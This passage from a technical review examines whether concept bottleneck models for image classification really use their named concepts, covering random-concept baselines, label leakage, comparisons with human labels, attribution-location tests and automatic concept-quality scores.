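| CLIP | ImageNet | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CLIP | CUB | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| Trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| Trained on CUB | CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

The remedy works fairly well with CLIP features. The random layer scores far below VLG-CBM on every dataset, although its 25.37% on CUB is still about 50 times the accuracy of guessing. The remedy fails with the network trained on CUB, where the random layer reaches 68.91%, 15 points above Label-free CBM and only 7 points below VLG-CBM.

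The random layer also did better on ImageNet when the image network had been trained on ImageNet's own classes, which suggests that this training helps explain the random layer's accuracy. Training a network to recognise 200 bird species pulls the photographs of each species together in its feature space, so almost any mixture of features takes a characteristic value for each species. A few such values can be enough to identify the bird. NEC counts the scores used in a decision but doesn't measure how much information each one contains, so an accuracy at NEC = 5 is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the accuracy of a random layer on the same image network.

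Comparing methods at the same NEC also puts some designs at a disadvantage. The method of An Yan and colleagues connects every concept to every class, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for the whole dataset. On CUB with CLIP features, its accuracy was 3.63%, far below that of the random layer.

### What the top five reasons leave out

Limiting the number of concepts is also meant to make short explanations complete. Many systems display only the few concepts that contributed most. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether those few are enough by keeping the five largest weights for each bird species, setting the rest to zero and counting how many predictions changed.

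| Method | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained with NEC = 5 | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| An Yan and colleagues | 98.34% |

If Label-free CBM had used only the five concepts with the largest weights, it would have given a different answer for about half the photographs. A person who read only those five would often miss concepts that determined the model's answer. This is good evidence against showing only a short extract from a long explanation.

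The pruning test is weaker evidence for VLG-CBM's concepts. That model already used only five concepts per class on average, so the test removed almost nothing. A random layer trained with the same limit should pass just as easily. The test measures whether the explanation is complete, and a complete explanation can still consist of meaningless names.

De Santis and colleagues point out another drawback of NEC. In a task with three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts, even if one class contains very different pictures, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead counts the concepts that matter for each decision. For each photograph and class, it counts how many of the largest contributions, ignoring sign, are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 10. The first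 three add up to 9.0 and the fourth brings the sum to 9.7, so the count is 4. NCC is the average of these counts.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy so that each prediction uses fewer of them, and reports that random concepts then raise accuracy less.

### Labels that give away the class

Even one or two concepts per decision can be too many if the concept labels identify the class. This can happen in VLG-CBM, which searches each photograph only for the concepts of its own species. To test this method with random words, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept with a word from a dictionary list and put "bird" in front of it, producing phrases such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the object detector more likely to find a match. They kept the number of concepts and their assignment to species unchanged.

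Suppose "bird pizza" replaces a concept for the Savannah sparrow. The object detector searches for it only in photographs of Savannah sparrows and draws a box around the bird in many of them. Those photographs get the label 1, and photographs of all other species get 0. The concept detector then learns to recognise Savannah sparrows under the name "bird pizza". With one such concept for each species, the label predictor needs to do little more than match each concept to its species.

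This is why random phrases hardly lowered VLG-CBM's accuracy. The explanations were short and the predictions correct, but the reasons were absurd. Neither an NEC of 5 nor a non-linear detector would prevent this, because the detector is matching the labels it was trained on.

De Santis and colleagues ran the same test on two models without this restriction, their own M-CBM and a version of VLG-CBM with every concept searched for in every photograph. Random phrases now lowered accuracy when decisions used few concepts. For M-CBM, real concepts were clearly better at three to five concepts per decision, but random phrases did as well by ten. Even with few concepts per decision, random phrases did much better than chance. De Santis and colleagues concede that limiting the number of concepts doesn't eliminate leakage.

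### Rounding the scores to yes or no

A soft score can leak even when the only concept is unrelated to the label. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four clouds of points. Each cloud has a concept value and a label, arranged so that knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. Clouds above the middle have the concept, and clouds below it don't.

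| Height of the cloud's centre | Concept | Label | Approximate soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Present | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | Present | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| −1 | Absent | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| −2 | Absent | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

If the detector applies the standard S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), to the height *h*, the four clouds get different soft scores. A label predictor can then learn that 0.88 and 0.27 mean label 1, while 0.73 and 0.12 mean label 0. Hard scores can't separate the labels, because 1 and 0 each cover one cloud of each label. In the experiment, soft scores gave 85.6% accuracy and hard scores 49.5%, about the same as tossing a coin.

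Lockhart and colleagues also repeated an earlier test in which a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "3" and "4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so neither concept was ever present. Soft scores still gave 67.3% accuracy, against 50.5% for hard scores. A 7 and an 8 are both clearly not a 3, but the detector gives them slightly different scores, and the label predictor uses the difference.

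Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make the general point in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things. In the worst case, the internal value behind a score could encode the entire image and still predict the concept.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests hard and soft scores on machine-written concepts by shuffling the concept labels before training, so that each image gets another image's labels. A CBM with hard scores then performs at or near chance, as it should, but Label-free CBM, which uses soft scores, stays almost as accurate as it was with the right labels.

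Rounding can throw away useful uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which uncertainty about whether the concept is present is itself a clue to the label. Hard scores gave 51.9% accuracy there, against 99.7% for soft ones. As a compromise, they ran the detector many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result to 0 or 1, and averaged the rounded results. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on that dataset, while accuracy on the four clouds stayed at 49.7%.

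Rounding also can't remove information about the species that is already in the concept labels. The usual CUB labels describe the species, so a list of rounded scores can identify it. Saralajew and colleagues took a CBM trained on these labels and fitted a new linear classifier to its concept scores. The classifier identified 69.0% of the birds from the soft scores and 68.5% from the rounded ones. When the CBM had instead learned from crowd workers' judgements of each photograph, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%.

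Almudévar and colleagues propose a remedy that has the same weakness. They add a penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed value, 3 if its concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so that the score has little room to encode anything else. But if "present" only means that the species usually has the feature, the penalty pulls the score towards a fact about the species.

### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

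Saralajew and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy on CUB the concepts could explain. They gave classifiers only the crowd workers' judgements of the 112 attributes in each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas CBMs that work from the photographs commonly exceed 70%.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained concept detectors on the species-level labels and limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

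| What each concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Moving from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Most of the information about the species therefore came from outside the small patch where a person might look for the named feature. However, the patch models are different networks and may be worse at recognizing images in general. Saralajew and colleagues present the result as evidence about where the information comes from, not as an exact breakdown.

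Joint training also made the concept scores more useful for identifying birds but less accurate as measures of the concepts they were named after. When the 33-pixel model learned to predict the species as well as the concepts, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55% and concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

Accuracy can also come from the length of the feature vector. A typical detector multiplies the image's features by the concept's weights and adds up the results. This sum depends on how well the two vectors align and how long they are. In one CBM, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in concept scores, and photographs with long feature vectors tended to score high on many concepts. Removing the effect of length cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

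Some models are designed to give the label predictor more information than a person reading the concept scores can see. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept as a vector but displays only a single score for it. Saralajew and colleagues found that such a model identified 76.9% of the birds, while a classifier given only the displayed scores identified 69.7%.

A model that uses its concepts as named could exceed 37.5%, because the crowd workers' judgements contain mistakes and a yes or no leaves out detail that a photograph shows, such as the exact shade of a wing. The audit also covers only one dataset. But it does show that the 112 named attributes don't fully explain an accuracy of 75% on CUB.

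### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers should try to control leakage rather than eliminate it, because most concept lists are incomplete. If a list for classifying animals omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles, however well it detects the other concepts. Nobody can list every concept that a task will need, and user studies suggest that people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. A practical model therefore needs some way to use information that the list leaves out.

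Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the model's internal representation keeps the information about the label that the listed concepts lack.
- Localisation: the information about each listed concept sits in a separate part of the representation, which is the part that changes when a person corrects the concept.

The main experiment compared two models that had only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. One was a strict CBM, whose label predictor was trained on the true concept values. The other added 500 unnamed neurons to the bottleneck, which could carry any information. Its training also penalized predicting the wrong species when all 22 concepts were set to their true values, which encourages the label predictor to use the concepts properly.

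The strict model reached 47.61% accuracy and the leaky one 73.31%, though they detected concepts almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two label predictors' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the penalty, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the strict one. By the usual measures, the leaky model with the penalty was about as interpretable as the strict one and far more accurate.

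This is a strong case against treating all leakage as a defect, but the named concepts still don't explain a gap of 26 percentage points. Comparing the largest weights doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed neurons contribute together. The pruning test would be more informative, since it would show how often the decision changes without them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list can't explain everything either. Such a model can't explain everything about the bird, but if it uses hard scores, it does show everything that its label predictor used.

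Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that some leaky models become almost impossible to correct when the list is incomplete, and that leakage can help a model exploit accidental correlations. Localisation is hard to train for directly, but the penalty seems to produce it. The paper's explanation, that neural networks favour simple solutions, is a hypothesis.

The defence doesn't apply to "bird pizza". No photograph in CUB shows one, so the concept's true value is always 0, whatever the species. But the model's score for the concept is almost enough to identify the species. This violates localisation, because the part of the model that represents the concept carries information that the concept doesn't contain.

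The proposed penalty is also hard to apply to machine-written lists, because it requires the true value of every concept for every training photograph, and these lists come without such values. An object detector or a language model could label the photographs, but any errors in the labels would carry over into the penalty, as would any information the labels contain about the class. Espinosa Zarlenga nonetheless considers models built on such lists the clearest case for allowing leakage, because the lists are always incomplete.

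If a designer accepts that argument, they can still use the extra information without giving it a misleading name. A nightclub classifier could have neurons labelled "other evidence" for lights, crowds and whatever else the image network detects, and display their total contribution. A score for "loud music" can carry the same information, but it looks like a reason for the decision. The "other evidence" total would show readers how much of the decision the named concepts leave unexplained.

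## Tests against human labels and image regions

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its score for "striped chest" has anything to do with the chest, so researchers need to check the score against something outside the model. Some compare it with people's answers about whether the chest is striped. Others check whether the score is based on the part of the image showing the chest, or alter the chest and see whether the score changes.

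### Three datasets and a fixed list

Debole and colleagues made the fullest comparison with human labels, published as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026. For each dataset, they gave every method the same human-written concept list, so human labels existed for every item. The comparison therefore leaves out items like "loud music" and tests only how well the methods detect concepts that people had already labelled.

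The first dataset was CUB, with its usual 112 concepts. The second, Shapes3d, contains computer-generated scenes with one object each. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The model predicts whether the object is a red pill. The third, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the model predicts the person's gender from 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs".

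Even these human-written lists contain doubtful items, such as "attractive" in CelebA and separate labels for a "slightly big object" and a "big object" in Shapes3d. But the labels in both datasets describe the individual image, whereas CUB's usual labels describe the species.

### How well machine labels match human ones

Debole and colleagues labelled the training images with CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. CLIP returns similarity scores, so they fitted a simple classifier for each concept to turn the scores into yes-or-no labels. The table gives the average precision and recall against the human labels.

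| | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, precision / recall | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO, precision / recall | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA, precision / recall | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

LLaVA's precision on Shapes3d was close to the roughly 12% expected from random yes answers, given that every scene has 5 of the 42 concepts. Grounding DINO found most of the concepts there, but more than four in five of its detections were wrong. Both models made these errors even though the concepts, such as the colour of a wall, are easy to see. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models, which had probably seen plenty of colours and shapes in training, struggled because the scenes look unlike the photographs they learned from.

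Information about the species probably explains much of the high agreement on CUB. Debole and colleagues' prompt to LLaVA begins "This is an image of", followed by the class name, and then asks about the concept. A model that has learned what crows look like can answer "black wings" from the name alone. CUB's concept labels are assigned by species, so this answer counts as correct even if the wings are out of view.

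Grounding DINO may have had a similar advantage. If Debole and colleagues kept VLG-CBM's class-by-class search and used the human labels to assign concepts to species, the detector searched only for concepts that counted as present, so false positives were almost impossible. This would explain why its precision was 97%, while Srivastava and colleagues measured 72% for the same detector on CUB. The restriction would help much less on the other two datasets, which have only two classes each.

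### Accurate labels from inaccurate concept scores

Debole and colleagues then compared an ordinary CBM, trained on the human labels, with LaBo, Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and a CBM trained on LLaVA's answers. They used five measures:

- Label F1 measures how well the model predicts the class, counting both missed cases and false alarms.
- Concept AUC is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to an image with the concept than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.
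- Leakage measures how much better the predicted concepts identify the label than the true concepts do.
- Disentanglement is 1 if each score is informative about only one true concept, and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them.
- Impurity measures how far the relations between scores and concepts depart from the relations among the true concepts, with 0 as the best value.

To measure leakage, they sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They train one linear classifier on the true values of the first *n* concepts and another on the predicted scores of the same concepts, and repeat this for every *n*. If T(n) and P(n) are the two label F1 scores, their formula is equivalent to

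leakage = Σ max(P(n) − T(n), 0) / Σ (1 − T(n)).

The denominator is the total room for improvement over the true concepts, and the numerator is how much of that room the predicted scores use. For example, if three concepts had T values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and P values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the positive gaps (P minus T) would add up to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The room (1 minus T) would add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0, so leakage would be 0.3.

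For disentanglement, a separate model predicts the true concepts from the scores, and researchers record how much it relies on each score. Let *p* be the shares of a score's usefulness that go to each of *k* concepts. Its disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σ p · log p,

with logarithms to base *k*. If a list has four concepts and a score is equally useful for two of them and useless for the others, D is 0.5. The impurity measure also uses these relations. It allows for correlations in the data, such as that between baldness and beards, by comparing the predicted scores with what the true concepts reveal about one another.

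| Dataset and model | Label F1 | Reported concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3d** | | | | | |
| Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| **CelebA** | | | | | |
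| Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| **CUB** | | | | | |
| Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
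| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Label-free CBM was almost as good as the ordinary CBM at spotting red pills, with a label F1 of 0.96, but its concept AUC was only 0.31. On CelebA, three of the machine-labelled models predicted gender better than the ordinary CBM, but their concept scores were much worse. LaBo did badly on CUB, and Debole and colleagues attribute this to it being the only model there that didn't use an image network trained on CUB.

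### What the AUC figures probably measure

An AUC of 0.31 is odd because it would mean that the detector ranks the wrong image higher 69% of the time, so reversing its scores would give a fairly good detector. Most of the machine-labelled models in the table have values below 0.5, and it's unlikely that so many of them learned their concepts backwards.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests another explanation. It retested Label-free CBM on Shapes3d and reported the same label F1 (0.96) and disentanglement (0.28), but a different concept AUC (0.72). On CelebA, the method's concept AUC rose from 0.41 to 0.68.

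The earlier figures may be areas under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores roughly the share of images that have the concept. The follow-up paper puts this share at 14% for Shapes3d, 22% for CelebA and 20% for CUB, and every value in the table is above the share for its dataset. This explanation is a guess, because both versions of the original paper call the measure the area under the ROC curve (the usual AUC), where chance is 0.5.

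The red pills example is weaker with the newer figures, since an AUC of 0.72 means that the scores do track the concepts, though poorly. The CUB result is now more striking. Label-free CBM has a label F1 of 0.67 across 200 species there but a concept AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so its scores carry plenty of information about the species but almost none about the concepts they are named after.

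### Reading the leakage figures

The low leakage figures on CUB don't mean that the models use their concepts as named. CUB's species-level concept values already identify almost any bird, so predicted scores can't do much better and the measure can detect little leakage. Debole and colleagues also warn that a model that predicts labels badly will show little leakage, as VLG-CBM did on Shapes3d, with leakage of 0.06 and a label F1 of only 0.52.

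Leakage scores can vary more on CelebA, where the CBM trained on LLaVA's answers scored 0.99, almost the maximum. The prompt is a likely cause. If LLaVA is told a person's gender before it answers whether the person has a goatee or wears lipstick, it can base its answers on gender, and a detector trained on those answers learns to recognise gender instead of goatees or lipstick. "Goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the most entangled concepts in that model. The ordinary CBM also leaked on CelebA, mostly through "big lips" and "bald", so human labels don't prevent leakage.

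Across models and datasets, concept AUC, disentanglement and impurity were strongly correlated, but leakage was not correlated with disentanglement or impurity. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in a classifier for news articles with pictures, where well-detected concepts leaked less information about the label than poorly detected ones. However, the study used machine similarity scores as the true concept values, so "well detected" means only that the detector matched another model's scores.

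### What 340 human-labelled images add

*Concepts Worth Having* also tests a compromise between human and machine labelling. People label the concepts in a few hundred images, and a method called VH-CBM extends those labels to the rest. It works in four steps:

1. CLIP turns every image into a vector.
2. People label the concepts in a small set of images.
3. For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the value for a new image from the labelled images whose vectors are close to it.
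4. A linear label predictor learns the classes from these predictions.

A labelled image has less influence on the prediction for a new image the farther apart the two are. Its influence is proportional to exp(−d²/2ρ²), where *d* is the distance between them and the method learns ρ from the data. If ρ is 1, this factor is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. An image far from every labelled one gets an uncertain prediction, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next.

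The table gives concept AUCs, for which guessing scores 0.5. Derma is a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven lesion types as the concepts and benign or malignant as the label.

| Model | Human-labelled images | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB | Derma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM | None | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM | None | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
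| Ordinary CBM | 340 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 340 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary CBM | All | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Even an ordinary CBM trained on only 340 labelled images detected concepts better than all three machine-labelled models on every dataset except CUB. For Shapes3d, labelling 340 images takes about 14,000 yes-or-no judgements, compared with two million for the whole training set.

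LaBo and VH-CBM both start from CLIP's image vectors. LaBo compares them with the vector of a phrase, while VH-CBM learns the concept from labelled examples without using the phrase. VH-CBM's much higher scores suggest that the image vectors contain a good deal of information about the concepts that LaBo's comparison with phrases misses. A version of VH-CBM built on DINOv3, an image network trained only on images, scored slightly higher still on all four datasets.

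VH-CBM's scores were also much better calibrated, meaning that a concept with a score of 0.7 is present about 70% of the time. This makes them easier to interpret than cosine similarities. But the method still depends on the concepts being visible, because the people who label the images must be able to tell whether each one is present.

These experiments provide little evidence about how well the best current vision-language models would label concepts. Debole and colleagues note that larger models might do better but are costly to run, and the follow-up paper compares the same three machine-labelled methods. De Santis and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-4.1, on CUB, but it also disagreed with many of the human labels, which are themselves noisy.

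### Where the evidence lies

A detector can agree with human labels and still respond to the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues raised this possibility in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues tested for it in *CBM-Bench* (2026), using six CBMs trained with human concept labels. Besides CUB, they used two datasets in which people had outlined the parts of objects. PartImageNet has 158 classes and 40 concepts, such as "car side mirror" and "fish fin". Their version of Pascal-Part has 20 classes and 89 concepts, such as "beak" and "headlight".

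Their test, the energy pointing game, starts with an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a concept's score. It then measures how much of the positive evidence lies inside the outline. If *A* is the map with its negative values set to zero, and *M* is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, the score is

EPG = Σ (M · A) / Σ A,

where both sums run over all pixels. Take the invented photograph from the last section on methods, in which the evidence for "striped chest" was 3.2 on the chest, 0.4 on the beak and negative in the background. Its score is 3.2 / 3.6, or 89%.

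The real scores were far lower. Alshami and colleagues describe typical scores of around 40% on CUB, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part with Grad-CAM, a common way to make such maps. The table gives the range of the six models' averages for each of three attribution methods. The second column shows the average share of the image that the outlines cover, which is the score a map would get if it spread its evidence evenly. Alshami and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it follows from the outline sizes they list.

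| Dataset | Evenly spread map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 12% | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 7% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 5% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

On Pascal-Part, two of the three methods place the evidence barely better than spreading it evenly would. Scores look best on CUB, but the outlines listed for CUB cover the whole bird, so the test appears to check only whether the evidence for "black wing" lies somewhere on the bird. Grad-CAM places most of that evidence outside the bird.

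Some of the low scores may be due to the coarseness of the maps. Grad-CAM usually works on a grid, which for these models would be 7 by 7, with each cell covering about 2% of the image. A left eye in Pascal-Part covers 0.35% of the image on average, so even a map confined to the correct cell would score only about 17%. Coarseness doesn't explain the low scores for large parts such as an animal's torso, however, and Input × Gradient, which works pixel by pixel, gives no higher scores.

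The test is a poor way to rank models, because the order depends on the attribution method. On CUB, the model MCBM came last with Grad-CAM and tied for first with Input × Gradient. The average correlation between the three methods' rankings (1 would be complete agreement) was 0.16 on CUB, 0.10 on Pascal-Part and 0.62 on PartImageNet. The models locate small parts badly under all three methods, but results from one method aren't enough to show that one model locates them better than another.

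Alshami and colleagues also used another image network to measure how similar a concept's highlighted regions look from one image to the next. The average similarity was between 34% and 52%. The researchers suggest that the detectors often respond to the whole object or its surroundings, which can look fairly similar across images even when the detectors rely little on the right part.

### Swapping one attribute

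Attribution maps are estimates, so a more direct test is to change the bird and see whether the score changes. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built a set of synthetic bird images that replace one of a species' usual attributes with another, such as a white throat on a species whose throat is usually black. A detector that responds to the throat should give "white throat" a high score and "black throat" a low one.

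People recognised the new attribute in 94.0% of cases and correctly rejected the old one in 96.8%, so poor image quality can't explain the models' failures. The best model that Bader and colleagues tested recognised the new attribute only 45.7% of the time, although CBMs reached up to 96.7% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs. The models in *CBM-Bench* did worse.

| | Detects the new attribute | Still detects the old one |
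|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 3% |
| Original CBM design | 28% | 39% |
| Concept embedding model | 33% | 48% |
| MCBM | 33% | 41% |
| Three models with hard scores | 31–34% | 48–50% |

Both papers describe the detection rates as below chance, since a coin toss would be right half the time. That comparison is a little harsh, because any given attribute is absent from most birds, so a sensible detector would predict "absent" more often than "present". The two columns together are stronger evidence, because every model detected the attribute that had been replaced more often than its replacement. One would expect this if the detectors recognise the species from the rest of the bird and then fill in its usual attributes. Bader and colleagues likewise conclude that the models memorise a set of concepts for each class.

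In all of these failures, people rather than a machine chose and labelled the concepts, and nearly all the concepts name something visible. Removing a concept like "loud music" from a list lets a reader check more of the scores, but it doesn't make the detector for "white throat" base its score on the throat.

The species-level labels can explain part of the problem on CUB, but not the results on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where the labels record which parts each photograph shows. Even accurate labels for every image don't show where in the image a concept appears. Yan and colleagues trained their model with outlines that mark these locations, and it located its concepts much better.

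### Hard scores, soft scores and the risk of correcting them

Three of the six models pass hard scores to the label predictor, and the other three pass soft scores. The table compares their accuracy with that of an ordinary network.

| | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, hard scores | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Labels, soft scores | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
| Labels, ordinary network | 73% | 77% | 89% |
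| Concepts, all models except MCBM | 95–96% | 98–99% | 96–97% |

Leakage is clear on PartImageNet. Its 40 concepts can't distinguish its 158 classes, since many kinds of animal have a head, a body, feet and a tail. Alshami and colleagues found that a classifier given the true concept values reached only about 12% accuracy. The models with soft scores exceeded 70%, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the named concepts don't contain. MCBM, which Almudévar and colleagues designed to keep such information out of the scores, still reached 72%.

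The high concept accuracy is weak evidence that a detector recognizes parts. The average PartImageNet photograph shows only about 3 of the 40 parts, so a detector that always output "absent" would be right about 92% of the time, and about 91% of the time on Pascal-Part. Debole and colleagues avoided concept accuracy for this reason.

For each concept, Alshami and colleagues divide the concept-task leakage described earlier, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y), by the information needed to identify the label, H(y):

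CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

In the earlier "white throat" example, the leakage was about 3.3 bits. Identifying one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits, so CTL is 3.3 / 7.6, or 0.43. Models with hard scores had almost no leakage by this measure, and models with soft scores had more. But a single hard score can carry at most one bit, so it can leak little on its own. The measure doesn't test how much information the scores carry together, and Saralajew and colleagues found that 112 rounded scores identified birds almost as well as soft ones.

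Hard scores also did better on purity, which measures how much better the best-matching score fits a true concept than the second-best does, averaged over all concepts. If two scores match "white throat" equally well, the difference for that concept is zero, and a reader can't tell from the model's behaviour which of the two represents the throat.

Another test deletes the most useful concepts one at a time and measures how quickly label accuracy falls. On CUB, accuracy averaged over all stages of deletion was 47% for the concept embedding model and between 7% and 11% for the other five models. The concept embedding model therefore draws its evidence from many concepts, so correcting one may have little effect.

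Alshami and colleagues combine three of these measures into a score for how risky it is to rely on corrections:

intervention risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity).

The score can range from 0 to 3, and models with hard scores generally had lower values. A designer should be careful with it. On Pascal-Part, the location term is about 0.93 for every model, so it raises all the scores without helping to tell the models apart. On CUB, the location term varies more, but the ranking depends on the attribution method. The equal weights are also a convention, which Alshami and colleagues acknowledge by calling the score a heuristic. The score estimates the risk from other properties of the model, without anyone correcting a concept to see what happens.

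## Automatic scores for concept quality

Most machine-written concept lists have no human labels or outlines, so researchers also use scores that a program computes from the list, the images and other AI models. Each score stands in for a human judgement, such as whether a phrase names something visible or fits its class.

### Whether a phrase evokes a picture

An early score of this kind came from outside the CBM literature, in *Learning the Visualness of Text Using Large Vision-Language Models*. Verma, Rossi and colleagues (2023) wanted to find the sentences in a long document that an image generator could illustrate. Nine people rated each of 3,620 sentences from 1 to 7 for how strongly it evoked a mental image. "The operation left a six-inch zipper scar on his chest" averaged 6.55, and "There's only one way to prove them wrong" averaged 1.22. The raters agreed only moderately, at 0.446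 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The researchers then trained CLIP further, matching each visual sentence to its own picture and every non-visual sentence to a single image of random pixels. If *t* is the vector of a new sentence and *n* the vector of the random image, then

visualness = 1 − cos(t, n).

On new sentences, this score reached an F1 of 0.865, compared with 0.694 for the same formula with ordinary CLIP. Averaging human ratings of the individual words gave 0.584, barely above random guessing at 0.531, so rating the words in "a loud, harsh cry" separately would be a poor way to judge the phrase.

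A real concept list would be harder to classify than this test set. Verma and colleagues used only sentences that CLIP had matched very well or very badly to pictures on the same page, and they excluded from the test those on which the raters were undecided. A sentence can also evoke a picture without describing something visible in a photograph. The raters counted as visual a sentence about a runner who realises that an injury will stop him from finishing, though a photograph couldn't show what he realised. "Loud music" might also pass because it evokes a nightclub.

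### The entropy of concept scores

Because a CBM can be accurate with random words, Tapli and colleagues wanted a score that would expose an irrelevant list before anyone trained a model on it. A vision-language model scores every concept against a photograph, and the method rescales the scores and keeps the 100 highest. It then turns each score *c* into a share *p* and computes the entropy *H* of the shares:

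pⱼ = exp(cⱼ) / Σ exp(cₖ)

H = −Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ.

Here are two invented photographs with four concepts each.

| | Peaked: score | Peaked: share | Flat: score | Flat: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 3 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Warm eyebrow | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.25 |
| White throat | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Long tail | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.25 |
| **Entropy** | | **0.53** | | **1.39** |

A low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign that the list suits the images. With 100 concepts, the maximum entropy is 4.61. A second version averages the scores over all photographs of a class before computing the entropy.

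The table gives the average entropy per photograph with two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP. The relevant lists are the ones GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet100 and Places365 and the human-written attributes for CUB.

| | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, relevant list | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
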